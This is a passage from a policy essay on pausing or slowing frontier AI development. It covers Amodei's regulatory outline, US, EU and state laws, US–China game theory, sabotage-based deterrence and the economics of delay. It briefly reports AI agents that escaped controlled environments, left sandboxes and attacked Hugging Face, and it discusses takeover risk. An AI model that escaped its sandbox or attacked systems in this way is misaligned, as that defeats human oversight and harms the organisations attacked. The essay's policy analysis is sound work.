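Amodei's proposal would also rely heavily on outside assessors. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a full day to say hello. At the time he asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His outline of 30 November adds controls on training and on a company's internal use of its models. It would apply only to frontier companies, and its five principles, as Diario TI summarises them, are:

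- Companies would assess their alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally. They would also report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed firms would test models, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, in a system modelled on bank supervision.
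- Companies would observe a waiting period before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
- Regulators would block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to compute caps, but he proposes no values and would leave them to a qualified agency.

The power over internal use would fill a gap, because a law that covered only releases would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The assessments before training also avoid part of the difficulty with the Sanders–Casar bill. Evaluators can't test a model before it exists, but they can check whether its developer could prevent a thief from copying the weights, or would notice an agent leaving its sandbox.

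In a passage quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, Amodei argues against a full pause on three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. The argument about authoritarian states would have little force against such a pause, so his answer would show how much weight the other two arguments carry. thezvi presumes that Amodei would still oppose it.

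Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the plan is too weak and said nothing in it would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because scientists don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the same problem affects their own organisation's preferred option, which also depends on assessors who can estimate risk.

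Critics who call the outline self-serving point mostly to Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but notes that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm.

Amodei now takes nearly the opposite position. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. He has promised to make the legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock doesn't believe him, but proposes a fair test in which someone writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports the bill.

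### What companies must do now

The European Union has the strongest law in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to train a model, although the Commission can later have it withdrawn. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead impose a pause at the same 10^25 FLOP threshold.

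California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has frontier AI legislation, but none of the three states has imposed a moratorium. A company that published an honest framework and reported every incident on time could keep training larger models.

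The federal government relies mainly on voluntary measures. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

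The mildest of the new federal bills, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would add little to this. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in early September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines for organisations on deploying AI agents safely, but following them would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams.

| Measure | What triggers it | What it stops | Status |
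|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations, or a forbidden ability | Training until rules exist; ASI permanently | In committee |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading a data centre | Construction until Congress passes a further law | In committee |
| AI Futures Project options | Depends on the option | Most capability research, or use of new models for it | Proposal |
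| Amodei's outline | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safety | The particular model or use | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A model's availability in Europe, if the Commission orders it | In force |
| California's law | 10^26 FLOP | Nothing automatically | In force |
| White House Accord | Signing it | Nothing | Voluntary |

### Voters, Congress and the President

In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 per cent said that AI is developing too fast, but someone can think so and want nothing stricter than better testing. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 per cent wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe, a position closer to the Sanders–Casar bill. Krueger, who campaigns for a moratorium, cites more recent polls and claims that most Americans, including 70 per cent of Democrats, would support American companies pausing unilaterally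 until Congress acts. Respondents may have pictured a pause of a few months instead of the indefinite one that he proposes.

The results of the November midterms are harder to interpret. Krueger reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Landes counts about 45 measures and reports that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The two evidently used different lists, but voters mostly sided against the industry by either count. Krueger thinks voters want a pause on AI itself. The ballot measures can't show this, because a resident who voted against a data centre over its noise may not object to the same company training a model elsewhere.

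Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to Landes. The Sanders–Casar bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democratic agenda on "day 1". Other Democrats have asked for less. Ro Khanna, who was the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called in September for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

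Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence" and would not "rein it in". He also opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so he probably didn't mean ASI in particular, but he rejects a slowdown either way.

The president's term runs until January 2029. Congress could override his veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote. A law that bans ASI and pauses all advanced development would therefore need support from many Republicans or the president to change his mind. Casar's narrower bill has a better chance. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after agents escaped from controlled environments,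 though supporting more oversight is a much smaller step than voting for a ban.

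## Would the United States and China slow down?

An American law against superintelligence would not bind Chinese companies, so American debates about slowing down tend to turn to China. Each government has to weigh the danger of building superintelligence too fast against the danger of letting the other build it first. A simple game-theory model shows what both governments would have to believe before either would slow down.

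### When racing pays

Suppose each government can either race or slow down, and neither sees any risk of a shared catastrophe. The table shows one government's score for each outcome, with 10 as the best. The other government's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 7 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 4 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whether its rival slows down (10 instead of 7) or races (4 instead of 0). So both race and score 4, although each would have scored 7 if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains by breaking the promise.

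Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe that harms both countries, such as a loss of control over ASI, and that each government counts this as a loss of 20 points. If only one country races, the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, which gives both countries an expected loss of 5 points, even though one of them slowed down. If both race, they take less care and the chance is 35 per cent, which raises the expected loss to 7 points each.

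| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 7 | −5 |
| Race | 5 | −3 |

Each government now does best by copying the other, which makes this a coordination game. Neither gains by racing if the other slows down, but a government that slowed down alone would lose the race and still face most of the danger.

Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe if one country races, p₂ the chance if both do, and L the loss. Slowing down is the best reply to a rival that slows down if

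p₁ × L > 3

because racing alone gains 3 points (10 instead of 7) before counting the danger. With L at 20, p₁ has to be above 15 per cent. Racing remains the best reply to a rival that races if

(p₂ − p₁) × L < 4

which means that the second racer adds less than 20 percentage points to the risk. If it added more, each government would slow down out of self-interest even while the other raced, and nobody would need a treaty.

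Both governments have to be afraid for either to slow down. If Washington put p₁ at 5 per cent, racing alone would score 9, so it would race. Even if Beijing believed the 25 per cent figure, it would then race too, because racing would score −3 and slowing down alone would score −5.

They also need some trust. With the numbers in the second table, a government should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it puts the two risks at 35 and 45 per cent instead, a one-in-three chance that its rival will slow down is enough. Inspections help because they give each government more reason to expect the other to comply.

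The scores are only illustrative, but they help explain why people disagree. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's example, in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, is probably playing the second game. Trump, who has called the threat a hoax, is playing the first game.

Some officials see the danger mainly in the other country's AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks its own racing is safe and its rival's is dangerous wants only the rival to slow down, so if both governments think this way, both will race.

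### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. In Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

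He told NBC that he and Xi Jinping favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China.

Beijing has been just as cool towards calls to slow down. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's September proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In the state-run Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts described the American debate as a disagreement over how best to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said companies "all want others to slow down while they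 keep running". The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's essay also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. This would explain how Xi could call for AI to remain under human control while Chinese newspapers mocked the idea of pacing. A government can endorse human control without giving up any chips. It can also do so while agreeing that people should be involved in military decisions, as the leaders reportedly did. Bessent said that agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

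Newspaper commentary isn't a formal refusal, though. The Trump administration has not proposed a mutual slowdown, so Beijing has not had to answer one. It might still say no, but its hostility to an American plan for staying ahead is weak evidence of how it would respond to a plan that burdened both countries equally.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. But Chan also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks. *The Limited Potential for a Pacing Deal*, Sinocism's notes to a podcast on Chinese politics, is similarly pessimistic and calls Amodei's plan for forcing China to comply misguided.

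### Could the United States slow down alone?

If an agreement is unlikely, the United States could still slow down without one. The usual objection is that China would carry on and take the lead. David Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that this objection overlooks how much Chinese companies depend on American progress. Chinese laboratories benefit from staying a few months behind. They can train on the answers of American models (distillation), adopt methods that others have proved, and buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. Some may also obtain stolen secrets.

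ChinaTalk estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of similarly capable models and finds an average gap of about seven months. The analyst thinks the real gap is about two months longer, because American companies often wait a while before releasing their best models.

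The second figure relies on work by the think tank IFP. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months are reassuringly close to Epoch's figure, but the evidence on distillation is scarce, and ChinaTalk notes that others' estimates vary quite a lot.

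A ChinaTalk analyst considers two ways of slowing down. The first is to limit the computing power companies may use to develop models, or their use of AI to automate research. The analyst concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power, so halving a company's computing power would shrink the lead by less than half.

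IFP's figures allow a rough check. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about 3.25 months. The table assumes that Chinese laboratories keep their present computing power and recover half of any lead by drafting.

| Share of research computing power that US companies keep | Advantage over Chinese laboratories | Lead without drafting | Lead with drafting |
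|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6-fold | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion for moderate cuts, but not for the AI Futures Project's 5 per cent limit. If companies now use half their computing power to improve their models, that limit would leave them a tenth of their research computing power. If they kept less than a sixteenth of it, they would have no advantage in computing power. At a tenth, their remaining lead would be about a month, which is well within the error of these estimates.

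A limit on automated research is harder to assess. Suppose American companies had to wait nine months before using a new model to develop its successor. If a Chinese company built an equally capable model seven months after the American one and put it to work immediately, it would start automating research two months before its American rival. With a 90-day wait, the American company would start four months before the Chinese one. Even with the nine-month wait, the American company might still keep its lead, because it would have far more chips for experiments. But if AI research accelerated sharply once automation began, a head start of a few months could matter a great deal, and the historical data behind the table can't show how much.

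In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose drafting, or learning from released American models, saves Chinese laboratories six months, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the real gap between the two countries might stay the same or even widen.

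ChinaTalk acknowledges that delaying releases wouldn't slow AI development, since capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. A delay would protect the public from a flawed product, but not from accidents during internal tests or from spies who steal an unreleased model.

Chinese laboratories may find it harder to learn from American models anyway. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and customers can still see the actions a model takes when it edits files or runs tests. A Chinese laboratory can learn from those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. Chinese laboratories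 seem to have learned most from American models in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

A complete halt would still put the American lead at risk. MIRI estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped. By ChinaTalk's argument, China might then struggle to pull far ahead because it would no longer have anyone to follow. An American government that wanted to stay in front could slow its companies down but not stop them for long.

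### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei sets much the same limit. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead and another in which China is close behind. It argues for tighter chip controls and action against distillation to bring about the first.

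Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because each time the benchmarks show China behind, people find another reason to worry. Some point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Others fear an exodus of talent, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

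Her argument is persuasive about those fears, but it doesn't settle whether a seven-month lead is enough. That depends on how long a slowdown would need to last and how much damage a Chinese lead would do. Still, a government that wants a larger lead before it slows down should at least say how large, because otherwise it can postpone the decision forever.

### Chips as a safety margin and an irritant

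Export controls affect both how long the United States could slow down alone and how willing China would be to join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces four million AI chips in 2027. Even then, its chips would provide only about 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, compared with 5 per cent in 2025. If that is right, controls that keep American chips out of China could preserve much of the American lead during a slowdown.

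The US Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the new rules are meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. IFP's 16-fold estimate includes those rented chips, so the US advantage should grow if the rules work.

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the controls have instead encouraged Chinese companies to become self-reliant and get more out of each chip, although it accepts that they bought time. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it can buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. The controls could both slow China in the 2020s and help it build an independent industry later. That would suit a short slowdown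 much better than a decade-long one.

Controls also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the November rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chinese leaders who already suspect that pacing is a form of containment will see each new restriction as further evidence. That lowers the probability they assign to an American slowdown, and in the second table they should race if it falls below one-half. An American offer to relax some controls in return for verified limits might raise that probability again, but it would sacrifice part of the safety margin if China cheated.

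### Restraint through sabotage

Two governments might also hold back because each could sabotage the other's project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state seeking dominance through superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, that the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that no state would try because it would expect this response.

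The threats escalate in steps, beginning with a state spying on its rival's projects. The state could then have insiders quietly corrupt a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the building. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

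MAIM could restrain even a government that doesn't expect a catastrophe, without a treaty or trust between the two sides. In the first table, racing alone scores 10 and mutual restraint scores 7. If the rival has a probability q of wrecking the project, and a wrecked project scores 0, racing alone is worth 10 × (1 − q), which is less than 7 when q is above 30 per cent.

A sabotage threat has weaknesses that nuclear deterrence mostly avoids. A nuclear power can wait until its enemy attacks and still retaliate, because some of its weapons would survive. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. Satellites can show a large data centre but not a better training method. A state that is unsure may wait too long, or may attack a data centre that was only serving customers.

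The sabotage also has to work. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI company can keep copies of its model's weights in several places, and a government can spread its chips out or put them underground. The threat of sabotage won't deter a determined state if an attack would delay its project by only a few weeks.

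Threats of more destructive attacks are less believable. An American president might hesitate to bomb a building in China, and a Chinese leader to bomb one in Texas, because the other side could retaliate with nuclear weapons. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and others, calls for clear rules of escalation partly to reduce this danger. But the two governments haven't even defined an AI incident for their new communication channel, so an agreed list of attacks and responses seems a long way off.

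Finally, it is unclear which act would trigger sabotage. A bid for dominance depends on intention, and ordinary commercial progress might reach the same point in small steps. If the threshold is fully automated AI research, both countries could race right up to it. If it is much lower, they would have to threaten each other's leading companies almost immediately. MAIM may deter an open, centralised dash for superintelligence, but it does little to deter the gradual competition the two countries have now.

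Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Deterrence doesn't address that problem if the first builder loses control before anyone can intervene.

### What other countries can do

Other governments can't order American or Chinese companies to stop, but some have tried to pressure them. At the UN in September 2026, 22 leaders backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council the next day, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The Council is the UN body that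 can bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

Middle powers have more control over their own markets. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, a Project Syndicate commentary by LaForge and Orr (2026), proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members act together. They would admit AI companies to their combined market only if the companies met agreed safety requirements, including independent audits and tests before release. They could also share testing facilities and set up a common system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr want the countries to agree on a programme before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

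The threat would be credible because a government needs no one's permission to keep a product out of its own market. But if the rules covered only products, their effect on the frontier would be limited, because a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally for research. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would close this gap by requiring a licence before development as well as before release, and by excluding companies that don't comply.

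Models that anyone can download are harder to keep out of a market. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese base models, according to the Trivium podcast, and a user who already has the weights can keep using the model even if its developer loses access to the market. An American administration that rejects foreign control of its companies might also retaliate with tariffs, and countries that rely on American models would suffer if the companies withdrew.

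Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for a milder agreement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
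- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI systems able to build themselves without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", but none of the four guardrails expressly forbids building them. The first comes closest, though how close depends on what governments would have to do if a developer couldn't show that people could step in. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these might specify this.

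On 2 September 2026, G20 members issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), in which they celebrate AI's promise for productivity and industry. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all members, including China, backed Washington's preference for using existing regulators instead of creating new ones. A text that every member can sign will probably be weak as long as Trump opposes international controls.

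British officials therefore speak of a coalition of the willing. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that Britain can't match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers. Britain does have a government institute that can test frontier models, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. A smaller group of countries could adopt common tests without waiting for the United States or China, and might then make them a condition of entry to its markets, as LaForge and Orr suggest.

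The timetable is slow compared with the industry's. Burnham hopes to secure the compact at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher four months after the summit.

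## What would a halt cost, and could it backfire?

Even if every government agreed to a halt and kept to it, people would wait longer for whatever stronger AI could do for them, investors would lose money, and taxpayers would have to fund the inspectors. A halt could also leave the world in more danger than before.

### What people would go without

Most proposed halts would block the development of new models and leave today's models running. The exception is the moratorium that civil society groups demanded in September, which also covers deployment and sale. The plan in *The Closing Window* would permit inference on existing systems because they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If developers had already built dangerous ones, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters. A halt would therefore disrupt ordinary users more if governments waited until dangerous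 models existed.

The largest possible loss from a halt is the lives that ASI could have saved through better medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If ASI could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in tens of millions more deaths. That is an upper limit, because ASI might not cure ageing, and new treatments need clinical trials and factories. Researchers could also keep using today's models to look for drugs during a halt.

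Slower growth would be another loss. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that advanced AI could raise growth to 10 per cent a year, a figure he set high to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Growth in the United States has averaged about 2 per cent over the past 150 years. If growth did reach 10 per cent, a one-year delay would leave people about 7 per cent poorer in each later year of fast growth than they would have been without the delay.

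### Would the economy crash?

Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending was up 77 per cent on the year before. Much of that money goes into data centres, and a halt could make some of it a bad investment.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, argue in Mint that countries would still get the economic benefits of running AI. They say companies would need chips, buildings and electricity for inference, and chip factories would switch to inference-only designs instead of closing.

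This is convincing about the hardware. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes for illustration that a frontier company uses half its computing power to improve its models, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research. If the company used the model-improvement half to serve customers instead, it could serve more than twice as many. Prices would probably fall, which would benefit customers more than the company.

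The argument is weaker about finance. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Investors are paying for models that don't exist yet. If a halt led them to value OpenAI at five times its revenue, its value would fall from a trillion dollars or more to about $350 billion. Similar losses at chipmakers and cloud companies could cause a recession even if every existing model kept working. ChinaTalk also expects a slowdown to hurt American AI companies, but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

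Customers would lose much more at first if a pause moved all computing power to safety research. Gan models a company that does this for seven and a half months, then resumes development at its original pace and uses the extra chips it has acquired to continue the safety work. Its customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but about half over the first two. In a stricter version, they get nothing for two and a half years. No company could survive that on its own revenue, so governments would have to pay for it.

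Enforcement looks cheap compared with these losses. Cankaya's target was for verification equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors. Even 10 per cent of the whole $725 billion would be less than 0.25 per cent of American GDP, and inspectors' salaries would add little. The larger burden would fall on researchers, who might need permission for work they can now do freely.

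### When does a year's delay pay?

A simple break-even rule shows how much safety a delay has to buy. Let V be the value of building ASI successfully, count a catastrophe as worth nothing, and let p be the chance of catastrophe. Building ASI now is then worth (1 − p)V on average. Suppose that waiting a year loses a share d of V but lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δ. Waiting is then worth (1 − p + Δ)(1 − d)V, which is better than building now if

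Δ > (1 − p)d / (1 − d)

If p is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent, the delay must lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the required reduction, in percentage points, for other values.

| Share of value lost by a year's delay (d) | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.5% | Impossible | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
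| 5% | Impossible | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

A higher p makes delay easier to justify, because the success it postpones was less likely. If p is smaller than d, delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the whole risk.

Much of the disagreement about pausing is about d. If only people alive today count, and the main benefit of ASI is that they live much longer, d is roughly the share of them who die each year, which is 2.5 per cent on Bostrom's assumptions. If all future generations count as well, a year's delay loses only a tiny part of what is at stake, so d is close to zero. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

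The value of d also varies between people. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year would lose from a delay unless it removed a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe entirely. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want ASI early, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should allow less delay.

The rule treats every catastrophe as total, doesn't count the value of the year people live through while they wait, and ignores pandemics or wars that might happen in the meantime. It also assumes that people don't mind gambling. Above all, it requires a value for Δ, and nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk. Δ must also be the halt's net effect on risk, so a halt that increases the danger fails the test whatever the value of d.

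### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom rejects the comparison of ASI with Russian roulette. He compares it with risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His models consider only people alive now, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. If ASI succeeds, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch ASI now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average when

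(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If ASI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Those limits don't tell anyone when to launch, since waiting may make ASI safer. Bostrom therefore derives the wait that maximises average life expectancy:

t = ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

Here p₀ is the risk if developers launch today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The rate r measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If t comes out negative, people should not wait at all. The formula gives these waits:

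| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's analysis, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The best wait is usually longer for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter for people who expect a much better life after ASI.

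He thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have a system capable of becoming ASI but before they deploy it widely. They could then study that system and use it to help with the research, which should produce rapid progress in the first weeks or months. After a year or so, the easier problems would be solved. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years.

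In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. One critic on LessWrong expected people to quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in favour of speed even though it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". A defender replied that the interests of existing people are one part of a sensible moral view and that it is useful to work out what they imply. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

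The models also support more delay than the 97 per cent figure suggests. Under Bostrom's formula, someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent risk and thinks safety work could halve it every year should wait about four and a half years.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) used a similar approach and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival would rationally accept more risk than is good for humanity. Better safety techniques might therefore tempt them to launch AGI sooner.

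### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and has a chance δ of ending humanity. People should continue while

δ × v < 10%

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

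If δ is 1 per cent, people should continue until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If δ is 2 per cent, δ × v is 12 per cent, so people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

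When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth has a limited value and can't justify a large risk of extinction, but longer life can. In slides from November, Jones (2025) calculates that people with a γ of 3 should accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction if AI would halve death rates. Jones and Bostrom thus agree more than you would expect from their headline numbers, because both arguments for taking large risks depend on AI extending people's lives.

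Results like these are fragile. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same type of formula and warns that its application to human extinction is largely unexplored. In *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses, then found a programming error in 2025. The corrected version recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not.

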